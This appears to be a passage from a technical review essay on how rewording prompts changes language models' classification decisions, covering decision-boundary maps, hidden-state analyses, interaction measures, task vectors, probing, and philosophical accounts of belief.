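The 50-by-50 maps that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024 look much more fragmented. Each prompt listed number pairs with their labels, such as "64 24" labeled "Bar" and "96 49" labeled "Foo", then gave a new pair for the model to label. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. The researchers generated the pairs so that a straight line or a circle separated the classes, or so that the classes formed two interlocking crescents.

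The fragments appeared even with 128 examples and in every model, from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of Llama to GPT-4o. Model size made no clear difference to how smooth the boundary was. For the open models, the researchers always took the more probable label, so random sampling can't explain the fragments.

More examples improved accuracy on 100 test points, but the regions stayed fragmented. This is likely because the test points came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covered the empty space around those clusters. As with the houses, a fragmented part of the map has little effect on users if few of their cases fall there.

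Llama 3 8B also produced five different maps when given the same 32 examples in five different orders. Swapping the names "Foo" and "Bar" should only have swapped the names on the map, but it changed the predictions in other ways too. When the weights of Llama 2 7B were stored with four bits instead of eight, predictions flipped mainly where the two labels had been almost equally probable.

Zhao and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and didn't count regions or label changes, so their results don't show how much more fragmented one model's boundary was than another's. They did find that training Llama 3 8B on straight-line tasks alone made its boundaries smoother on circles, crescents and tasks with three or four classes.

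### Why the two kinds of map differ

The main reason is probably that the model gets the rule from a different source in each kind of task. Llama's training data included a great deal about age, education and pay, and rewording the introduction to the income prompt doesn't change what the model learned from it. In the synthetic tasks, the model's only evidence for the rule is the list of examples in the prompt, so reordering the list changes how it processes all of that evidence. This is a much bigger change than rewording the opening sentence of the income prompt, even though neither should affect the answer.

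The studies also changed different parts of the prompt. Mayne and colleagues kept the label names, so switching to "Foo" and "Bar" might still have disturbed the income map. The models' size and age may matter too. The open models that Zhao and colleagues tested had at most 13 billion parameters, while Llama had 70 billion.

Finally, each of Zhao and colleagues' maps comes from a single prompt, while the income map averages the results of 50 prompts. If every prompt had produced scattered specks near the boundary, but in different places, the average would show a smooth band of intermediate shades. The parts of the income map far from the boundary look stable, so they can't have had many specks under any prompt. Inside the narrow region, the separate maps could be as ragged as Zhao and colleagues', and publishing a few of them would show whether they are.

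### Newer models

In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from early 2026, in a similar way to Zhao and colleagues. They used 20 tasks with two numerical features, including crescents, spirals and checkerboards. Each prompt contained 60 labelled points, and the model labelled a 20-by-20 grid of points in batches of 100. The researchers repeated this with the grid points in ten different orders and took the majority label for each point.

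They then compared the maps with those of 252 conventional classifiers. The best match was a Gaussian process, which gives nearby points similar predictions. It agreed with Claude on 91.6% of cells, and most of the disagreements were near boundaries or in ambiguous areas. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest example agreed on 91.0%. Each region in that classifier's maps contains at least one example, so the maps have no isolated patches in areas without examples. Claude's maps were therefore probably much more orderly than those of 2024. Distance-based methods were also the best matches for Qwen3-235B, an open model.

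Part of the improvement may come from the majority vote, which removes specks that appear in only a few of the ten runs. A single run, which most users would rely on, could look rougher. Garnelo and Czarnecki also didn't vary the instruction, the label names or the order of the examples, so their maps don't show whether a newer model's boundary still moves when these change.

An orderly map with two features also doesn't show that a model will do well on tasks with many. When Garnelo and Czarnecki varied the number of features on 11 datasets, Claude was the only one of nine methods whose accuracy fell as features were added. With 16 or more, it usually did no better than always choosing the most common class. On the full datasets, the closest of the 252 classifiers matched only 64.8% of its predictions. The columns were labeled with numbers instead of names, so the model couldn't use what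 it knew about the subject. A model that predicts income from 16 named features might do much better.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 50-version income map on a model from 2026. Two recent studies test its main implication, that rewording mostly affects borderline cases, on tasks where the cases are texts rather than points on a grid. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked models whether a fixed procedure could check a requirement or whether checking it needed judgement. A procedure can clearly check "Logs are retained for twenty-four months", while "the disclosure is adequate" clearly needs judgement. When a program reworded the requirements using fixed templates, Claude Opus changed its label for 33% of borderline items but only 5% of clear ones. For GPT-4o the figures were 44% and 7%. Although the temperature was 0, some of these changes may be variation between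 runs, which is also greatest when the two labels are nearly tied. Rhodes notes that the effect depends on the model and on the method of rewording.

The other study, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), had models label texts under 64 prompts and compared the results with human coding. It measures disagreement with the Gini impurity, which for two labels is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of prompts that give one of them. This is zero when all 64 prompts give the same label and 0.5 when they split evenly. Labels often varied most across prompts for texts that people also found hard to code, but the strength and even the direction of this relationship varied between models. The prompts combined six components, such as a role for the model and explicit classification rules, so they were not paraphrases, and a change of label between two of them can be justified.

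## What changes inside the model when the wording changes

Maps show which labels flip after a rewording, but not why. Researchers who run a model on their own computers can record what happens between the prompt and the label. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer gives every token a new list of numbers, called a hidden state. The last token's final hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. The gradient of a probability with respect to a hidden state lists how fast the probability changes as each number in that hidden state changes.

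### A bound on the effect of rewording

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, use these quantities to explain why prompts with the same meaning can produce different answers. Suppose that two wordings produce the hidden states *h*₀ and *h*₁ in the same layer. Let Δ*h* be the difference *h*₁ − *h*₀, and let *g* be the gradient of the log probability of a token *y* at *h*₀. If Δ*h* is small, then

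log *p*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *p*(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ *g* · Δ*h*.

The dot product *g* · Δ*h* equals the length of *g* times the length of Δ*h* times the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so, to the same approximation,

|change in log probability| ≤ ‖*g*‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖.

If equivalent prompts had almost identical hidden states, this bound would be close to zero and their probabilities would nearly match.

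Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 templates and 500 items from each dataset. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts rose from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product of the distance and the gradient still grew. In an image classifier they trained for comparison, pictures of the same class moved closer together through the first three of its four stages. They conclude that language models spread equivalent prompts apart instead of clustering them, and that this makes the models sensitive to wording.

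Typing errors usually moved the hidden states furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases that replaced one to three words. Typing errors often split a word into different tokens, while these light paraphrases leave most tokens unchanged.

### Does a large bound mean a large effect?

A large bound allows a large change in probability but doesn't guarantee one. If the displacement is (10, 0) and the gradient is (0, 1), the bound is 10 but the effect is 0. A displacement of (0, 1) is a tenth as long but has an effect of 1. In a space of 3,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so most of a long displacement could easily have no effect on the answer.

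The rise of the bound across layers is also weak evidence. The difference in the answer's probability between two prompts is the same whichever layer a researcher examines, so a looser bound in a later layer doesn't increase that difference.

The distance of 70 is hard to interpret because hidden states get longer from layer to layer. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 before comparing them, but they can't have done this for the language models, because two vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth in length as well known in models of this type, and *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) explains that it happens because each layer adds a vector to a running total. If the added vectors are independent and have length 1, the total after *L* layers has a length of about √*L*, so a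 later layer has to add a longer vector to have the same influence.

Two hidden states of length 1 with a 20° angle between them are 0.35 apart. If both have length 200 instead, they are 69 apart. The extra distance has little effect on the next layer, because the layer rescales its input first. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains that the computation depends far more on a hidden state's direction than on its length.

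The growing length of hidden states probably isn't the whole explanation. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, normalised their distances and still found that hidden states under two prompts moved apart in almost every layer. But the two prompts were different questions about the same text or image, so the states had to diverge. Growing length also affects the bound less than the distance, since gradients tend to shrink as hidden states get longer.

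Some divergence in hidden states is unavoidable even for equivalent prompts. Four of the 12 templates end in "Answer:", so their last token starts out the same, and its hidden states diverge only as the layers bring in information from the rest of the prompt. To show that a model disperses equivalent prompts, one would have to compare the angle between hidden states for two wordings of the same question with the angle for two different questions in the same wording.

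Another weakness, which Liu and Chu acknowledge, is that the approximation relies on a gradient, which describes the function only near *h*₀. The "bound" can therefore be too low as well as too high. For example, the function *h*² has a gradient of zero at *h* = 0, so the formula gives a bound of zero there, but moving to *h* = 3 changes the function by 9.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied longer distances in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They replaced the last token's hidden state after the first layer with a mixture of the states from two prompts, and shifted the mixture from one state to the other in 50 steps. For prompts with different continuations, such as "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. For similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud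 of dust", the output changed almost evenly. The jumps were sharper in larger models.

A gradient may therefore predict the effect of a one-word substitution well but the effect of a new template badly, if changing the template crosses one of these jumps. Comparing *g* · Δ*h* with the actual change in log probability for each pair of prompts would test this.

### Forcing the hidden states together

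Liu and Chu also tested their explanation with an intervention. They ran a prompt up to a chosen layer, replaced its hidden state with the one from an equivalent prompt, and let the model finish. They then compared the resulting log probability of the correct answer with that of the equivalent prompt. For Qwen1.5 4B on ARC-Challenge, the results were:

| Point of replacement | Average difference in log probability | Equivalent ratio of probabilities |
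|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 2.49 | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through | 1.66 | 5.3 |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 2.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 0.73 | 2.1 |

The difference shrank in all 11 models, and later replacements always had a larger effect. Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that the distance between hidden states causes prompt sensitivity.

The result is nearly guaranteed, though, because the last token's final hidden state determines the next token. Replacing that state in the final layer would reduce the difference to zero in any model, however far apart the two states were. The experiment shows that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, but not that the *length* of the displacement matters, because the replacement removes both its length and its direction. A better test would remove only the part of Δ*h* that lies along the gradient in one run, and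 an equally long part at right angles to it in another. If the distance explanation is right, both removals should reduce the difference about equally.

### Templates and questions

Liu and Chu also calculated how much of the variation in the correct answer's logit came from the template and how much from the question. The template contributed more in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2. This seems alarming, since the question should determine the answer.

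A template can change the logit of the correct letter without changing which letter is most probable. Suppose the logits of A, B, C and D are 5, 3, 2 and 1 under one template and 1, −1, −2 and −3 under another. Every logit is 4 lower under the second template, but A is still the most probable letter. This could easily happen here, because five of the 12 templates end with the text of the last option and contain no request for a letter. After such a prompt, a small model may start a new line or a sentence, which makes every letter less likely as the next token.

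They also found that the log probabilities of incorrect options changed by about as much as those of correct ones, which is what we would expect if templates raised and lowered all the letters together. Repeating the analysis on the *difference* between two options' logits would show how much templates affect the model's choice between them.

The bound also correlates with PromptSensiScore, which measures how often two templates differ in whether the answer is correct. The correlation holds within each series of models, but each series has only two or three sizes, and size affects many things besides the bound.

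### Interactions among words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for the cause in how models combine the words of a question. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. To measure such an effect, the researchers hide words and record a score *v*, which is the log-odds of the correct answer. With all other words hidden, the interaction between these two is

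*I* = *v*(both) − *v*("green" only) − *v*("hand" only) + *v*(neither).

If the four scores are 2.0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0, the interaction is 1.5. For a larger set of words *S*, the formula adds and subtracts the scores of all its subsets:

*I*(*S*) = Σ (−1)^(|*S*| − |*S*′|) *v*(*S*′), summed over all subsets *S*′ of *S*.

The interactions always add up to the model's score, but this is true of any function, so it is no evidence that a model works this way. The largest 3% to 5% of interactions were enough to reproduce the scores closely, which is better evidence.

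Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. In one example, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model switch from the right answer to a wrong one when asked which animal does not lay eggs. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" stayed at about 0.6, but the one among "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When a model's answer changed, about half of its large interactions reversed sign. Most large interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) also finds that internal states can change even when accuracy stays similar.

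The paper's measure of sensitivity divides the change in each large interaction by its average size under the two templates, then averages the results. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5 72B Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral 7B. A value of 1.27 corresponds to an interaction that grows or shrinks by a factor of about 4.5, so even the most stable model looks very unstable. However, any reversal of sign scores 2, the maximum, whether the interaction goes from 1 to −1 or from 0.11 to −0.01. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing models than for judging how unstable any one model is. Models with higher values tended to give less consistent answers.

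Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- **Instruction training:** almost all models trained to follow instructions were less sensitive than their base versions.
- **Size:** larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- **Dense architecture:** models that use all their parameters for every token were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of them. A new template may send the same question through different parts of such a model.
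- **Examples in the prompt:** adding solved examples reduced sensitivity, and the first example usually helped most.

The effect of examples is the easiest to isolate because the researchers could add them without changing the model, whereas models with different architectures also differ in their training. But an example shows the model that it should reply with a letter. The score is based on the probability of the correct next token, so some of the improvement may be in the format of the answer rather than in the model's understanding of the question. The same could be true of instruction training. The four patterns also held on open-ended tasks with paraphrased and reordered instructions, so they aren't limited to multiple-choice letters.

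All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among few words, and interactions among many words stayed the most sensitive. Part of that difference may be arithmetic. An interaction among *k* words combines 2ᵏ scores, so if a new template shifts each score by an independent random amount, the interaction typically shifts 2^(*k*/2) times as much as a single score, which is 2 times for two words and 32 times for ten. Qin and colleagues used a method that favours a small number of large interactions, which may reduce this problem.

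### Do different prompts evoke the same task?

Hidden states can differ in many ways that don't matter, as long as the model recognises the same task. In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can represent a task. Todd and colleagues called theirs a function vector, and Hendel and colleagues called a closely related one a task vector.

To find the function vector for naming capitals, researchers give the model prompts with examples such as "Japan" and "Tokyo" and record the average output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. They then shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show the task, insert one head's average output at a time, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct capital. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that raise it most. Adding this vector to the hidden state for "Egypt"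 in a prompt without examples can make the model answer "Cairo".

*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Vectors from instructions also worked. In the best models, they raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% without any other instruction. But the vectors for the two kinds of prompt came mostly from different heads. The 20 most effective heads for each kind had only seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Even four is well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 on average. Davidson and colleagues point out that their method can't rule out a common representation elsewhere in the model.

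*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) emphasizes the overlap more. It reports that when the model answers correctly, prompts with examples and prompts with instructions rely on shared components, including attention heads whose outputs correspond to words that describe the task. Restricting the analysis to correct answers makes agreement more likely, so the result doesn't show what happens when a rewording changes the label.

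Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that a model can contain a stable representation of a task without relying mainly on it. They tested seven relations between words, such as opposites, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles across formats. They then looked for attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same relation regardless of format, and added those outputs together to form "concept vectors". In each of the four models, the top 20 heads for concept vectors and the top 20 for function vectors had at most four heads in common.

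They compared the two kinds of vector on prompts that mixed opposites with French translation. For "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. Adding a vector for "opposite" had these effects:

| Source of the vector | Largest increase from the function vector | Largest increase from the concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
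| French questions | the start of a French word, +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the task. The concept vectors had more consistent effects, but almost none when the prompt didn't already contain the relation.

Switching from examples to instructions, or from open questions to multiple choice, is a much bigger change than a paraphrase. Davidson and colleagues found that models used nearly the same attention heads for short and long instructions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for probes trained on hidden states to distinguish true statements from false ones. Probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another, but probes trained without an instruction did not transfer reliably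 to prompts that asked whether a statement was correct. Paraphrases therefore seem to share more of the model's internal processing than different formats do.

### Testing a direction on unseen wordings

For a classifier, the main question is whether the model represents the predicted label the same way under every wording. To test this on the income question, one could write 20 variants, record the hidden state *h* before each answer, and train a probe on the states from 15 variants. The probe computes *w* · *h* + *b* and predicts "above" if the result is positive. It is trained to predict the label the model gave, even when that label is wrong. One would then test the probe on the other five variants and new combinations of age and education.

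Testing a probe on unseen wordings matters because it can learn features of the wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), a direction meant to capture honesty separated the two classes almost perfectly on the original questions, with an AUC of at least 0.9997. The AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so guessing gives 0.5. On paraphrases of held-out questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. Measuring how much of such a drop is due to wording requires the probe's score on the same held-out questions in their original wording.

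A probe could reach high accuracy by detecting age and education and ignoring the label, because most income labels are the same under all wordings. The informative cases are those labelled "above" under one unseen wording and "below" under another. A predictor that ignores wording gets exactly one of each such pair right, so its accuracy on these cases is 50%.

In the final layer, the difference between the logits of "Above" and "Below" already defines a direction that predicts the label under every wording, so finding that direction there would not show how the model reached its answer. A test is more informative if it uses middle layers and includes variants in which letters stand for the labels, with A meaning "above" in some and "below" in others. If the model reasons before it answers, the hidden state should come from just before the label, because at the end of the prompt the reasoning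 has not started yet.

In the last step, the researcher intervenes by adding a multiple of *w* to the hidden state under an unseen wording and letting the model finish. If the model uses this direction, the label should flip from "below" to "above", cases near the boundary should need the smallest push, and a push the other way should reverse the effect. Random directions of the same length should have much less effect. When B means "above", the push should make B more likely. If it doesn't, the direction represents a letter rather than a judgement about income. The intervention is needed because the probe might have found something like the concept vectors, which are stable but have little influence on most answers. A direction that passed all these tests would be good evidence that the wordings share one internal criterion.

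Cheng and Kriegeskorte's experiment comes closest to this design. They fitted maps that turn hidden states under one prompt into those under another, then applied the maps to new texts and images in six models. The simplest map, which adds the same vector to every hidden state, explained the largest share of the change. More flexible maps that also rotate, stretch and mix the dimensions brought the model's answers closer to those under the second prompt. The maps changed little when the researchers paraphrased the second prompt.

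The same method could show how a rewording moves the boundary. Suppose the model's label depends on whether the score *w* · *h* exceeds a threshold, and a new wording adds the same vector *d* to every hidden state *h*. Every score then changes by *w* · *d*, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. If *d* is perpendicular to *w*, no label flips, however long *d* is. If the new wording instead rotates or mixes the dimensions of *h*, scores can change by different amounts for different cases, which is an interaction between case and wording.

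A failed intervention would be harder to interpret. Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the hidden state of only one token in one layer, so information from the original prompt could still reach later layers through the other tokens. If the label doesn't flip, the direction may be irrelevant, or the rest of the prompt may have outweighed the change.

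## When a model can be said to have a decision boundary

Suppose that with one wording of a prompt, a model predicts that a 33-year-old graduate earns above $50,000, and with another, below. The model may have a single dividing line that it applies with some noise, a different line for each wording, or no line at all. Each possibility implies different results for new wordings, so they can be tested.

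### Behaviour and what lies behind it

With a fixed template, a fixed readout and deterministic settings, a model gives each case exactly one label. If both labels occur, the places where the label changes form a decision boundary in the model's behaviour. Any fixed rule that produces both labels has such a boundary. Even if someone labelled the 1,920 income cases by coin toss, there would be a boundary separating about half of all pairs of neighbouring cases. The existence of a behavioural boundary is therefore not evidence about how a model works.

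The claim that a model has an internal boundary is much stronger. It means that the model computes something like a score for each case and compares it with a threshold, however the case is worded. Anyone who knows the score and the threshold could then predict the model's label under a new wording.

### Four readings of the same labels

A formula from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, makes the possibilities more precise. From a model's answers to several prompts about a case, they infer a number *z* between 0 and 1. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief, for example that a patient has kidney disease. For a yes/no question with wording *v*, they assume that

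log-odds of answering "yes" = *a*ᵥ + *b*ᵥ × log-odds of *z*.

The threshold for a given wording is the value of *z* at which the right-hand side is zero, because that is where the model's more common answer changes. The slope *b*ᵥ measures how sharply the answer changes there. If the threshold is 0.5 and *z* is 0.6, the model answers "yes" 60% of the time when *b*ᵥ is 1 and 98% of the time when *b*ᵥ is 10.

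The table shows four ways to read a model's answers, using invented probabilities of the label "above" for graduates of four ages. Each cell gives one probability for each of two wordings.

| Reading | In the formula | Age 20 | Age 28 | Age 32 | Age 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One boundary with noise | same threshold, large *b* | 0%, 0% | 20%, 20% | 80%, 80% | 100%, 100% |
| One boundary per wording | different thresholds, large *b* | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 100% |
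| Graded tendency | same threshold, small *b* | 35%, 35% | 46%, 46% | 54%, 54% | 65%, 65% |
| No boundary | no *z* predicts the answers | 70%, 30% | 20%, 60% | 40%, 80% | 60%, 20% |

A noisy boundary and a graded tendency differ only in how many years it takes for the chance of "above" to rise from low to high. They look identical at temperature 0, because the program always picks the more likely label. Telling them apart requires label probabilities or repeated runs at a higher temperature.

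### One boundary, expressed with noise

The best evidence for this reading comes from the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder tested. The tests used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who may have chronic kidney disease, players who may be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, the models answered 16 prompts, estimating how likely something was in three and making a decision in the other 13.

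Twelve of the decisions presented the same choices in three ways. For example, one prompt told the model to answer "yes" if the probability was above 20%. Another told it that missing a true case was four times as bad as a false alarm. A third offered a bet that won four points if the event occurred and lost one point otherwise. Anyone who maximises their expected score should switch from "no" to "yes" at 20% in all three.

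For GPT-5.6 Terra, the fitted thresholds were close to the instructed ones in all three framings. For the most capable models, a formula fitted to two framings also predicted decisions in the third quite accurately (an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8), which should be possible if a model has an internal boundary. Giving *z* two dimensions instead of one brought no detectable improvement. The income map for Llama 3.3 70B is also consistent with an internal boundary, because its labels were stable except in a narrow band.

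In the capable models, the inferred *z* ranked cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time when predicting answers that weren't used to infer it. This is also weaker evidence for a shared boundary than it looks, because a ranking stays the same when the threshold moves. The fitted thresholds are better evidence, but Smolin and Wilder plot them for only three models.

Reasoning makes a model's decision boundary harder to define. Smolin and Wilder had two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B, write five separate pieces of reasoning about a case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Typically, about half of the variation in a case's probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Part of the apparent noise is therefore a difference between runs that persists within each run. One could say that each run has its own boundary and the model's boundary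 is an average over runs.

### A separate boundary for each wording

Weaker models in the same study fit this reading better. For Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, the threshold depended on the framing. Models often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent probability. Their answers still tended to change from "no" to "yes" as *z* rose, whatever the framing.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) contains an even clearer example. It compares the probabilities that models gave under a standard prompt with those they gave when the prompt also said they would be scored by mean squared error. On a diabetes task, Llama's answers to the standard prompt had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, but adding the scoring rule changed them by about 25 points. Llama apparently had a different, fairly repeatable set of answers for each prompt.

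This reading may be enough for a company that uses one frozen template, since the line for that template is stable. But one can make it fit any disagreement after the fact by giving each wording its own line. To test the reading, one could use half of the cases to locate each wording's line, then predict the labels of the other half. The wordings should also rank the cases in the same order. If they don't, they elicit different criteria rather than different lines on the same criterion.

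A shifted boundary may also be a reasonable response to a different question. Smolin and Wilder point out that risk aversion could explain a higher threshold for bets. For example, a cautious person might think an event has a 25% chance and still turn down a bet that pays four to one.

### A graded tendency

A boundary may look sharp only because each answer is reduced to the likelier label. If a model's probability of "above" rises gradually from 45% at age 20 to 55% at age 60, this method puts a boundary at 40. The resulting map would look as sharp as one from a model whose probability jumps from 1% to 99%. In Smolin and Wilder's plots, the less capable models show this kind of weak, noisy relationship between *z* and their decisions. A graded answer also seems appropriate for the income question, because age and education leave a person's income uncertain.

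However, a model can be uncertain about a case and still answer consistently. It could estimate that 55% of 30-year-old graduates earn more than $50,000 and answer "above" every time, since that is the more likely label. With a threshold of 0.5 and a *b* of 20, it would do so in 98% of runs. Stronger models came closer to this pattern, so the graded reading fits their stated probabilities better than their decisions.

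For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from all of a model's other answers combined. Asking such a model for a probability may therefore be a quick way to find which cases lie close to its decision boundary.

### No boundary for the task

Zhao and colleagues' fragmented maps are the main evidence for this reading. On such a map, a user can't infer a case's label from the neighbouring cases on either side of it, even when those two share a label. If the fragments also change from run to run, the user can't learn where the boundary is, because its position in one run doesn't help predict its position in the next.

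This is also the hardest reading to establish. Labels can look scattered on a map because the readout is faulty or because the model's rule uses a feature the map leaves out. Suppose a model labels houses by a simple combination of area, bathrooms and bedrooms. A map of only area and bathrooms could look disorderly if it mixes houses with different numbers of bedrooms, even though a flat plane would separate the labels if all three features were plotted. The maps that Garnelo and Czarnecki made with Claude Opus 4.6 were also much more orderly than the 2024 maps. A claim that there is no boundary should therefore name the model, the task and the wordings tested.

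### The same model on different tasks

The same model can fit different readings on different tasks. On the diabetes task, changing the prompt moved Llama's probabilities by about six times the spread between its repeated answers. On a heart-disease task in the same study, the shift was almost as large, at 24 points, but the repeated answers had a standard deviation of 16. Llama seems to have a repeatable boundary on the diabetes task that moved with the prompt, while its heart-disease answers both shifted and were very noisy. On both tasks, changing the prompt moved DeepSeek's probabilities by only slightly more than the spread between its repeated answers.

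Subject matter has a similar effect on factual statements. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a model's support for a statement persists across its related beliefs. Across 12 models, the median score was 0.88 for locations of cities, 0.74 for definitions of words and 0.71 for uses of medicines. The test doesn't involve rewording, but these differences are another reason not to apply a conclusion about one task to another.

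### Consistency as a condition for belief

Hase and colleagues (2021) ask a closely related question about beliefs in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we may as well call a raccoon's internal state a belief, because we use the ordinary logic of belief to predict what the animal will do. They then test whether models behave as if they had beliefs, including whether a model gives the same answer when someone paraphrases the question.

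The models Hase and colleagues tested had only about 100 million parameters. They gave the same answer to both phrasings in 69.5% of paraphrase pairs in one dataset and 25.8% in another. In the first dataset, consistency was 92% when the model's original answer was correct and 61% when it was wrong. Hase and colleagues conclude that the models had belief-like qualities only to a limited extent, and that such qualities come in degrees.

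The 25.8% figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency. One item in that dataset asks which award the chemist Mary Good received and lists several correct answers. A model that names one award under the original wording and another under the paraphrase is right both times, but the test counts this as a failure. The income question doesn't have this problem because only one of its two labels can be correct.

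*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. It should be accurate on questions whose answers we expect the model to know. It should be coherent, which includes giving the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should take the same form across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output.

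They argue that coherence alone is too weak a criterion because other properties can pass the same tests. A representation of what most Westerners believe would also be stable under rewording. A model could label incomes consistently because it represents what most people would guess about a person, rather than its own best estimate. Consistency under paraphrase is therefore necessary for a single internal boundary, but it doesn't show what the boundary divides.

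Herrmann and Levinstein also doubted that anyone could identify stable beliefs from a model's behaviour alone, partly because a model can't collect its winnings from a bet. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken this objection, because the strongest models' decisions about imaginary bets still matched their other answers.

A model can have a decision boundary without having beliefs. A spam filter has one, though few people would say it believes anything about the messages it sorts. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related point that an internal state can represent the world without being a belief, because beliefs have a special standard of correctness, truth. Researchers can therefore use the tests from this literature without settling whether language models have minds.

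### How much inconsistency is too much

People are inconsistent too. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but tend to act as if their own were superior. He calls this a case of in-between believing, where it isn't quite right to say that the person has the belief or lacks it. If having a belief required perfect consistency, we would have to say that people lack many ordinary beliefs.

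On his dispositional view, to believe something is to be disposed to speak, act, reason and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it, much as an extravert is someone disposed to behave like one. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* argues that this approach handles in-between cases especially well. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. The dispute affects which evidence matters most. A table of labels under many wordings is direct evidence of a belief if beliefs are patterns of dispositions. If a belief is instead a stored internal state that causes behaviour, the labels are only indirect evidence, and experiments on hidden states matter more.

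In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel applies his view to language models. Because they may not be conscious, he defines a weaker notion, "belief*", that requires only the right behaviour. The model should consistently assert the claim when asked, often rely on it when it is relevant, rarely deny it, and keep to it unless new evidence appears. These conditions allow some lapses. Schwitzgebel thinks models meet them well enough for widely known facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. But when he asked ChatGPT 4.5 whether waffles are better than eggs, it sometimes preferred waffles and sometimes eggs. He recommends no fixed cut-off for attributing a belief*, only that the attribution be good enough for the purpose at hand.

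*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tests whether models lie, so it first has to establish what a model believes. It does this by checking that the model's answers to related questions are consistent. Larger models pass these checks more often.

A belief can be firm without having a precise boundary. Someone can be sure that most surgeons in their fifties earn more than $50,000 and that most 17-year-olds don't, yet have no particular age in mind at which a graduate's income passes that amount. If a paraphrase test contains mostly clear cases like these, a high score supports attributing beliefs about those cases to the model. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a precise boundary between them, because only borderline cases can reveal one.

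### Asking a model for its own boundary

The question matters in practice when a model explains its own predictions. In their main experiment, Mayne and colleagues had seven models label every case in the income, house-price and heart-disease grids, then asked each model to revise each case so that the model's answer would change. They called a revision valid if the model had already given the revised case the other label.

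In one condition the model could change as much as it liked, and in the other it had to make the smallest change that would work. For valid revisions, the researchers also measured how much further the model had gone than necessary, as a share of the greatest possible distance between two cases. These are averages over the seven models:

| Task | Valid, any change | Valid, smallest change | Overshoot, any change | Overshoot, smallest change |
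|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 13% | 2% |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 36% | 3% |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 36% | 2% |

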